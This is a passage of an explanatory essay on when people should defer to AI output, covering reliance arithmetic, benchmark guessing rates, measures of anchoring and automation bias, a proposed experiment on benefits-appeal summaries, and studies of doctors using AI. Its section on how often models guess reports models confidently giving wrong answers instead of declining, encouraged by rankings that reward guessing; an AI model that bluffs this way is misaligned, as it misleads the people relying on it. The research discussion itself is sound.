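Following an AI can be reasonable, though calling its output a heuristic can make this sound like a lapse in reasoning. People rely on what others tell them all the time. Few patients check a radiologist's reading of a scan, and most would do worse if they tried. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony, and accepting it from a reliable source is reasonable. Wharton Executive Education (2026) says that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in structured, well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

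Some arithmetic shows how strong this case can be. Suppose a person gets 70 percent of a set of yes/no questions right and an AI gets 90 percent right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing whether one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the other. Out of 100 questions, the expected results are:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Person wrong** | 27 | 3 |

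They disagree on 34 questions (27 + 7), and the AI is right on 27 of those, or 79 percent. If she always follows the AI, she gets 90 right instead of 70. Without other information, her chance of being right in a disagreement is only 21 percent, so she should overrule the AI only if something about the particular case raises that chance above 50 percent. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would get 97.

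Independence is a strong assumption, because a misleading file could lead them both to the wrong answer. But the case for deferring doesn't depend on it. The AI gets 90 questions right and she gets 70, so however much their errors overlap, the questions that only the AI gets right outnumber those that only she gets right by 20. Overlap does change how much their agreement should reassure her. If their errors are independent, they agree on 66 questions and are right on 63 of them, or 95 percent. If she also misses every question that the AI misses, they agree on 80 and are right on 70 of them, or about 88 percent.

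The same habit can fail badly in a particular class of cases. Suppose a rule changed last month, and the AI is right on only 40 percent of appeals under it, while she is still right on 70 percent. If their errors are again independent, they disagree on 54 of every 100 appeals, and the AI is right in only 12 of those 54, or 22 percent. She gets 40 of the 100 appeals right by following the AI, but would get 70 right on her own.

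An AI can easily have a good overall record despite doing badly on such a class. Suppose one appeal in ten falls under the new rule, and the AI gets nearly 96 percent of the rest right and 90 percent right overall. Over 1,000 appeals, an official who always follows it gets about 900 right, while one who follows it except on the new rule gets about 930. The two might have identical skills and the same software, but the second knows where the AI is weak, which the first can't learn from being told that it is 90 percent accurate.

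People inspect outputs that surprise them, which is one way to find weak spots, but they can only be surprised if they already expect something. The official's disagreement with the AI is useful only if he notices it, and he may not if he reads the draft before forming a view. Plausible errors are also less surprising than absurd ones, however harmful they are. Even noticing a conflict isn't always enough. Skitka's students had accurate gauges that contradicted the wrong instructions, yet they still followed most of those instructions.

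### How often models guess

People could tell much more easily when to defer to an AI if it indicated where its knowledge ran out. Good human advisers often do this. Maynard's example is a doctor who says a question is outside her specialty and sends the patient to a cardiologist. Maynard thinks language models have no built-in equivalent and sound equally confident whether their training data on a topic was rich or sparse.

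The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models decline to answer when they don't know. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The models have no search engine or other tools and are instructed to answer only if confident. Another model grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal product to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain as not attempted.

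The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better:

guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and 5 partially right, and declines the other 15. Its guessing rate is 20/40, or 50 percent, although only 20 percent of all its responses were wrong. A model with a high guessing rate may still be right most of the time, but when it lacks the correct answer, it tends to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

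Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, two newer OpenAI models. The Claude and OpenAI figures are for the models' maximum effort setting. The effort setting can change the rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4 percent on medium effort, compared with the 11 percent it scored on high.

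A model can know more than another and still be riskier to rely on. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the October questions correctly, and its guessing rate implies that it got between 4 and 5 percent wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall score of 48, which the firm calculates by subtracting the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. Together with a guessing rate of 50 percent, that score implies that Opus 5.5 got roughly 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in five of the answers it gave was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon. A reader who sees only the answer, and not the model's record, can't tell which error rate applies.

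These are not error rates for everyday use. The questions are difficult, and a model with web search will often find a fact it couldn't supply without searching. On the other hand, the test includes an instruction not to answer when unsure, which most users don't think to give.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes much of models' guessing to the way developers compare them. Most rankings count only correct answers, so a model can score higher by guessing than by declining to answer. The article compares two older OpenAI models on a factual test. o4-mini declined 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

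The low rates for the Gemini models show that a model can decline most of the questions it can't answer, so Maynard's claim about surface confidence no longer holds for every model. This ability should make deferring safer on questions of fact. It helps much less when a model confidently applies last month's rule, because the model has no indication that anything is missing. It also doesn't help the benefits official, who can't tell from his summary that the worker's email was left out.

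## How the influence is measured

Someone who has read an AI summary can't observe how they would have decided without it. Researchers therefore infer the influence by comparing a person's answers before and after seeing the output, or by comparing the answers of people who saw it with those of people who didn't.

### How far an estimate moves

Suppose an official puts the chance that a claim is improper at 40 percent. He then sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 55. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from his first estimate to the advice that his final estimate covers:

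weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Moving away from the advice gives a negative weight, and overshooting it gives a weight above 1.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if a person averages two estimates according to how precise each seems, giving the advice a weight of w implies that it seems w/(1 − w) times as precise as the person's own estimate. At 0.75, the official treats the AI as three times as precise as himself. When two estimates are independent and equally precise, the best weight is 0.5, but people usually give advice less weight than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found that people moved on average 32, 37 and 48 percent of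 the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low, neutral and high quality, respectively.

The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives erratic values when the two are close. An official who starts at 59, sees advice of 60 and ends at 55 gets a weight of −4. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often clip such values to between 0 and 1, which can hide the size of the effect. One alternative divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the movement. With a first estimate of 40 and advice of 60, final estimates of 45 and 30 both score 0.25, although 30 is a move away from the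 advice.

Rosbach and colleagues also fit a regression, which uses many cases to estimate how strongly the final answers depend on the first answers and on the advice. This avoids the division, but the two influences are hard to separate if first answers and advice rise and fall together, as they will when both reflect the same evidence.

Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. An average of 0.5 could mean that every official moved halfway to the AI's number, or that half of them adopted it and the rest ignored it. The weight also doesn't show whether the estimates became more accurate. Moving from 40 to 55 brings an estimate closer to the true figure if that figure is 58, but further from it if it is 35.

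Asking for a first estimate may itself change how people respond to advice, since they have now committed to a number. The anchoring index doesn't require one. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a calibration group estimate a set of uncertain quantities. They took a low and a high anchor for each quantity from the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Other participants judged whether the true value was above or below one of the anchors and then gave their own estimate. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the experiment, there were 15 quantities, 53 students in the calibration group and 103 who saw anchors. The index compares the gap between the two sets of answers with the gap between the anchors:

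anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports an average of 0.49 for Jacowitz and Kahneman's study and 0.61 for its own online experiment. The anchors in the online experiment often contained real information about past values, which probably explains much of the difference.

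### Following and overriding

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often report the agreement rate, which is how often people's final decisions match the AI's, or the switch rate, which is how often people change their first decision after seeing the AI's. A high agreement rate doesn't show that the AI influenced anyone, because people might have reached the same decisions without it.

A trial in Wisconsin shows how often a person's decisions can match a tool's recommendations without being influenced by them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's bail decisions with the recommendations of a risk assessment tool, which the judge saw in a randomly selected set of cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 75.5 percent of the cases where the judge saw them and 69.9 percent of the cases where the judge did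 not, so showing the recommendations raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

The same problem affects measures of harm. In the example from the previous section, the woman and the AI are both right on 63 of 100 questions, only the AI is right on 27, only she is right on 7, and both are wrong on 3. Suppose she answers first and then sees the AI's answers. She switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 27 questions that only the AI got right and on 4 of the 7 that only she got right, and she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

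| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | (63 + 18 + 3) / 100 | 84% |
| Wrong AI answers that match her final answer | (4 + 3) / 10 | 70% |
| Wrong AI answers that she adopted after a right first answer | 4 / 7 | 57% |
| The same 4 errors as a share of her right first answers | 4 / 70 | 6% |
| The same 4 errors as a share of all questions | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Right AI answers that she adopted after a wrong first answer | 18 / 27 | 67% |

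The 70 percent figure overstates the harm, because she would have missed three of those seven questions without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used definitions of over-reliance that include errors people would have made without the AI. Another ten looked only at cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was correct, but not both, as the 57 and 67 percent figures do.

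Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports over-reliance as a share of the times people were initially right, while Rosbach and colleagues report it as a share of all AI-assisted assessments. In the example, the first method would give 6 percent and the second 4 percent, and another paper could report the same behaviour as 57 percent.

Comparing people's first and final answers also has limits. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer already agrees with the AI's advice. The AI may still have made that person more confident. People also change their minds without advice. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists judged the same images twice, first alone and then with AI at least two weeks later. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right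 side of a 25 percent threshold, so someone who wavered between 24 and 26 could have crossed it by chance. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens without advice.

If participants' answers weren't recorded before they saw the AI's help, a researcher can compare separate groups with and without help, sorting the questions by whether the AI was right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for a form of help based on a model's top two answers. The help raised accuracy over the unaided baseline by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The paper interprets this difference as over-reliance. That seems too strong, because although people may have followed some wrong answers, those who had the help did no worse than the baseline on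 either set of questions.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

If officials refuse more claims after seeing a risk score, they may have become better at recognising improper claims, or they may just require less evidence before refusing one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It uses the hit rate H, here the share of improper claims that officials refuse, and the false alarm rate F, the share of proper claims that they refuse. A function Z converts each rate to a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Then:

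discrimination: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means officials are better at telling the two kinds of claim apart. A lower c means they need less evidence to refuse. The figures below are invented, and the accuracy column assumes half the claims are improper.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| Score lowers the threshold | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 | 69% |
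| Score improves discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |

In the second row, officials refuse 42 of every 100 workers with a proper claim, up from 30, but accuracy hardly changes, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the increase.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of words contained a particular theme. AI recommendations lowered people's threshold for saying yes, but didn't significantly change their overall accuracy or their ability to tell sets with the theme from sets without it. Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". But people without AI were quite reluctant to say yes, so a lower threshold wasn't obviously worse.

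Researchers can apply the same formulas to advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treats following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. The woman in the earlier example has a hit rate of 18/27 and a false alarm rate of 4/7, so her d′ is about 0.25 and her c about −0.31. The negative c means she is inclined to accept the AI's answer when it contradicts hers, and the low d′ means she can barely tell when it is right.

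### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Without this distinction, the same person can appear to rely on an AI both too much and too little. A person who accepts four of the seven wrong AI answers that contradict her own correct ones appears to over-rely on it. But if she scores 84 and would have scored 90 by always following the AI, she also appears to under-rely on it.

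They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Hers is (18 + 4) / 34, or 65 percent. They then compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. If the questions contain enough clues to show who is right every time, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79 percent, and score 97. By this definition, she under-relies on the AI, even though she also accepts some of its errors.

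Her shortfall of 13 points has two parts. A decision-maker who also followed the AI only 22 times, but always chose the best occasions, would score 63 + 22 + 7 = 92. She therefore loses 5 points by following the AI too rarely (97 − 92), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 8 by following it in the wrong cases (92 − 84), which they call discrimination loss. To compare different tasks, they divide both losses by the maximum possible gain from combining the two sources instead of using the better one alone, which here is 7 points (97 − 90).

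The two losses need different remedies. Telling her that the AI is 90 percent accurate might make her follow it more often, but it wouldn't help her recognise its mistakes. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions in which the original researchers had suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused only a small loss. Following it on the wrong questions caused a much larger one.

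This method's weak point is the ideal decision-maker. Real files rarely contain enough clues to settle every disagreement, and a researcher who assumes they do will blame people for errors nobody could have avoided. Guo and colleagues therefore describe ways to estimate upper and lower limits for the ideal score.

### What to compare the output with

An agency deciding whether to buy a summary tool needs to know how officials perform with and without it. But if their decisions differ, the cause may be having any summary at all, even one written by a clerk. Comparing AI summaries with human-written ones of similar length would test that.

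A researcher can also keep the text the same and change only its label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a policy message that was randomly labeled as coming from an expert AI model, labeled as coming from a human expert, or left unlabeled. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it. Researchers need to check this because a label that nobody believes will have no effect, whatever people think of AI.

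*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied the real and stated sources of relationship advice independently, which lets researchers distinguish the effect of the text from that of the label. The experiment used the 50 texts from each source that readers had rated most human-sounding. This makes the labels easier to believe, but it also means the AI texts are not typical of what a chatbot writes.

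A label can also change more than one belief. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) warns that describing one attribute of something may lead people to infer others. An official who learns that an AI wrote a summary might also assume that nobody checked it. A difference in responses between labels would then partly reflect the official's view of unchecked work.

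### When to ask, and what to ask

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This design makes it easy to see who changed their mind, and it filters out much of the variation between people. But the benefits official reads the summary before forming a view, so if committing to a first answer makes people stick to it, these experiments may understate the influence on him. Asking for a decision only after showing the advice is closer to ordinary use but requires more participants.

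Researchers can check whether people notice an influence by asking them, after the decision, whether anything in the output affected it. They should ask this as an open question before mentioning slant, because mentioning it could make people look for it. They can then compare the answers with the measured difference between groups. That difference is an average, so someone who denies being influenced may still be right.

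Repeating the questions a week or a month later shows whether the change lasts. Some participants will have dropped out by then, and if one group has lost more than the other, the groups may no longer be comparable.

Decisions in field trials have real consequences, but the correct answer is often harder to find out. In the Wisconsin trial, nobody could observe what people who had to pay bail would have done if the judge had released them without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead compared how often the judge released people without bail who then stayed out of trouble, with and without the tool. Suppose this happens in 60 of every 100 cases without the tool and in 63 with it. Random assignment makes the total share of people who would stay out of trouble if released the same in both groups on average, so the tool must have reduced unnecessary bail by 3 cases in 100. This works only if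 the tool affects people's later behaviour solely through the judge's decision. A judge who sees the tool in some cases may also apply what they learn from it in the others, which would make the measured difference too small.

### Engineered and default output

In some experiments, researchers edit an AI system's output or instruct the system to include a particular slant or error. This engineered output can show that a mechanism exists. For example, if officials grant fewer appeals when a researcher deletes a worker's email from an AI summary of the case, omissions can change decisions. The experiment doesn't show how often AI summaries omit such emails. To measure that, researchers need many examples of default output, which is what the system produces in response to an ordinary request.

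The share of errors can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose correct advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points over the unaided baseline and wrong advice lowers it by 20. If half of the advice is wrong, people with AI do worse on average:

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 points

If only 5 percent is wrong, they do better:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = +8.5 points

Researchers often plant errors in AI outputs at rates far above real ones, since a study with rare errors would need a huge number of cases. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a registered trial with doctors, planned to include errors in three of the six cases that one group saw. Such a trial can estimate the harm from a wrong recommendation, but not the net effect of using the AI at work. The high error rate may also change how people behave, since participants who have caught two mistakes will probably check the remaining cases more carefully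 than people do in ordinary use.

Rosbach and colleagues used the real errors of a working image-analysis model instead of planting errors. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest, partly because many came from datasets it hadn't been trained on. Real errors can therefore be common, and their rate still depends on which cases the researcher chooses.

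### Threats to validity

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to help. *Demand effects in survey experiments* tested this in studies with over 12,000 participants and argued that features of online surveys make them fairly robust to this problem. When researchers plant errors in the AI's output, the bigger concern may be that participants suspect a trap and are more careful than usual.

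The stakes and participants in experiments often differ from those in real workplaces. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, many of them on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and about a third simulated the AI. A crowd worker paid a flat fee has good reason to accept the AI's answer and move on, though an official with a backlog may have good reason to do the same.

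Models also change faster than studies of them can be published. Benk and Miller's 2026 paper used advice from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Findings about how people respond to a wrong recommendation may well hold for newer models, but measured error rates probably won't, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

Finally, researchers can analyse the same data in many reasonable ways and report only the analysis that gave a significant result. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist has a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the participants were AI models rather than people. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the anchoring index ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.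 The paper also cites a large replication project in psychology in which 97 percent of the original studies had significant results but only 36 percent of the repeats did. The usual remedy for selective reporting is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

### How many participants

Small effects need large samples. Suppose a researcher compares the average ratings of two equal groups and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80 percent power, at the 5 percent significance level. The number needed in each group is approximately:

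n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The researcher needs about 100 people per group to detect a d of 0.4, and 15.7 / 0.0196, or about 800, to detect a d of 0.14. If the standard deviation of officials' ratings is again 20 points, a d of 0.14 is a difference of only 2.8 points.

The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average, enough to detect a d of about 0.32 if they are split into two groups. A study that is too small will usually miss a small effect and exaggerate any it finds. With 50 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.39 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.14, any significant result in the right direction will be at least about 2.8 times its actual size.

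Asking participants for ratings both before and after they see the AI output can reduce the number of participants a study needs. If the two ratings have a correlation of r within each group, adjusting for the first rating multiplies the required sample size by about 1 − r². With r = 0.7, a study that would have needed 800 people per group needs about 410.

### A design for the benefits appeal

A reader with access to officials could test the summary tool on twelve closed appeals, with the names removed and each file shortened to about 20 pages. Three experienced referees, working without AI, should agree on the right outcome of each appeal, with six to grant and six to refuse. Requiring agreement makes the files easier than average, but that is worth accepting to have a known answer. The reader would then ask the tool once for a one-page summary of each file, without a recommendation, keep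 whatever it produces, and record the model version, the date and the exact prompt.

Then randomly assign the officials to three groups:

| Group | What the officials get | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A | The files only | Unaided baseline |
| B | The files and the default summaries | Effect of ordinary use |
| C | The same as B, but two summaries omit a decisive document | Effect of an omission |

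The two altered summaries should cover appeals that the worker should win and whose default summary mentions the decisive document, such as the email asking to stay on day shifts. Only that mention should be deleted. Everyone can open the full files, and the software records which pages they read and for how long. Officials see the files in random order, decide each appeal once and rate its strength from 0 to 100. A small bonus for each correct decision gives them a little more reason to decide carefully. At the end, the researchers should ask what the officials remember of the evidence, then whether the summaries affected them, and only then whether they noticed anything missing. Group C should be told about the deletions afterwards.

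The main outcome is the percentage of appeals that each official decides correctly, compared between A and B. If officials are right about 75 percent of the time, their scores over twelve files might have a standard deviation of 16 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points (d ≈ 0.31) then requires about 160 officials per group, or 480 in all. Scores on the two altered files alone vary much more, so the smallest difference detectable with the same groups is about 10 points. If too few officials are available, law students could take part after some training, but the results would then apply to law students.

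The study would also calculate d′ and c for groups A and B, treating a refusal as "yes", to see whether the summaries make officials more accurate or just harsher. It would preregister all of this, including the rules for excluding anyone who rushes through.

If B does better than A overall but C does worse than A on the two altered files, then the summaries help on average, but an omission leads officials to refuse some workers who would have won without the tool. If C does as well as A on those files, the page records will show whether the officials found the email themselves.

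## Anchoring and automation bias: the evidence from doctors

Researchers can often establish the right diagnosis for a case in advance, so experiments with doctors can show whether an AI output improved or reduced their accuracy. Two easily confused effects recur in these experiments. Anchoring shifts an estimate, while automation bias produces a wrong verdict or an oversight.

Suppose a pathologist is checking a tissue sample for a genetic test that needs at least 25 percent tumour cells. She correctly estimates 30 percent, then sees an AI estimate of 10 percent. If she lowers her estimate to 27 percent, she has anchored on the AI's number but still correctly accepts the sample. If she lowers it to 20 percent, she wrongly rejects the sample, which is automation bias as well as anchoring.

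Anchoring can also improve an estimate. If the true figure had been 12 percent, moving towards 10 would have helped her. Automation bias is an error by definition, and it can occur without a number, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

### Estimating tumour cells

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring and automation bias in the same people. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, two were trainees and one was a non-physician who worked with pathology samples. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with AI. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

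Estimating the percentage of tumour cells is difficult because it refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover, and some kinds of cell are much larger than others. If a pathologist overestimates it, the laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a falsely negative result, which can affect treatment.

The AI made participants more accurate on average. Without a countdown, their estimates missed the true figure by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 points with the AI. With a countdown, the average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 points with the AI.

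Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using their 25 percent threshold, the minimum for one common type of DNA test. Participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates. They corrected a wrong verdict in 29 cases and overturned a right one in 38, or about 7 percent of all AI-assisted estimates. An earlier review that the paper cites found rates of 6 to 11 percent in other medical specialties.

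So the switches did more harm than good, even though the average error fell. Someone who moves from 60 to 45 when the truth is 40 becomes much more accurate but keeps the same verdict. A move from 26 to 24 when the truth is 26 adds little error, but it makes the verdict wrong. A hospital that looked only at average error would have missed the 38 overturned verdicts.

The anchoring was substantial. In the regression, participants gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, so someone who first said 40 and then saw 60 would typically have ended up near 50. Participants could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, but bad advice still moved them, with a weight of 0.30 when the AI's estimate was further away.

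The figure of 0.74 is probably too high, because nobody repeated the task without AI. An estimate that is far off is partly bad luck, so a second attempt will tend to land closer to the truth, and therefore closer to an accurate AI estimate, even if the person never sees it. The same problem probably inflates the overall weight of 0.44, though it's hard to say by how much.

Time pressure made participants rely more on the AI. With the countdown, the weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Participants overturned 19 correct verdicts in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. That seems premature, since 19 widely varying estimates could easily produce such a gap by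 chance. A ten-second timer also only imperfectly reproduces the pressure of a long day with too many samples.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up the four experience bands. People with more than 15 years of experience would therefore score about 0.18 lower than people with less than five, though only two participants were in the lowest band. People who felt more confident working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident working with it relied on it more. Causation in the second result could run either way, since agreeing with the AI may make people feel more confident.

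Relying less on AI helps only when its advice is bad. Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced pathologists may also ignore accurate advice, and that participants overall seemed reluctant to accept an AI verdict that contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was right.

### Does experience protect?

An earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. It had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

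| Experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half of the grades wrong.

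A more accurate AI system could therefore make experience look less valuable than it is. With wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, overall accuracy works out to about 62 percent for inexperienced radiologists and 71 percent for very experienced ones. If only 5 percent of suggestions were wrong and people reacted to them in the same way, accuracy would be about 77 and 80 percent. The two groups would then be nearly equal on average, but a patient whose mammogram the AI got wrong would still be much better off with a very experienced radiologist.

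The experiment exaggerates the problem in some respects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that the AI's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The radiologists also never graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. A radiologist who graded 60 percent of mammograms correctly alone, 80 percent with right advice and 40 percent with wrong advice would show a gap of 40 points, but wrong advice would have caused only 20 of them.

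Neither expertise nor experience reduced anchoring among the German legal professionals in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), who chose a sentence after seeing a sentencing demand. In the first of three studies, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the participants knew it was random, and in the third they produced it themselves by throwing dice. In all three, their sentences moved towards the demand. The number seems to have made arguments that fitted it come to mind more easily.

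The dice, like the wheel of fortune, are a purer test of anchoring than the mammograms, because it isn't foolish to trust an eleventh suggestion after ten correct ones. Experience may have helped the radiologists and not the lawyers because a radiologist can see from the image that a grade is wrong, while nothing comparable in a criminal case shows how many months the sentence should be. If so, experience should protect people best when they can check the advice against something. This is only a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways.

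Experts may also be less willing to admit that an anchor has influenced them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment that manipulated house listing prices. Experienced estate agents anchored on those prices as strongly as students did, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. Requarth argues that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's sense of the problem has shifted. A neuroscientist could reject every comment an AI makes on a grant proposal and still worry afterwards about the issues it raised. Requarth acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked scientists using AI in their own field to see whether this happens.

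### Cancers the software didn't mark

In the earlier mammography experiment, people followed a wrong suggestion. A newer one tested the other form of automation bias, in which people miss what the system omits. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, which a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten professional mammogram readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases the tool got wrong, including 14 cancers it did not mark.

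On those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 percent when they worked alone to 39 percent with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations on these images, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. This change seems too small to explain the fall in detection by itself. Perhaps the readers looked at the cancers almost as much with the tool as without it, but were more inclined to dismiss what they saw.

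False alarms had no such effect. On 14 cases where the tool marked something harmless, the readers became better at recognising that there was no cancer, with specificity rising from 21 to 39 percent. This would be surprising if they simply followed the tool. The tool's scores may explain it. Each mark had a score from 0 to 100, and the tool displayed those scoring 10 or more. In one normal case, the marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged that case when they worked alone, but only two did so with the tool. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case even a false alarm gave them useful information.

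The readers could check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but a missing mark gave them no particular place to look. Similarly, the omitted email gave the benefits official no reason to open page 112.

Despite these results, the best evidence from actual breast screening suggests that AI improves it. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. If readers had been missing more cancers, more would have appeared between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not worse. Readers may well have missed some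 cancers because the AI did, but the trial suggests that they found more additional cancers than they missed in this way.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

Unlike a system that only marks an image, a chatbot can suggest a diagnosis and give plausible reasons for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors who know about chatbots' weaknesses still follow their mistaken advice. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

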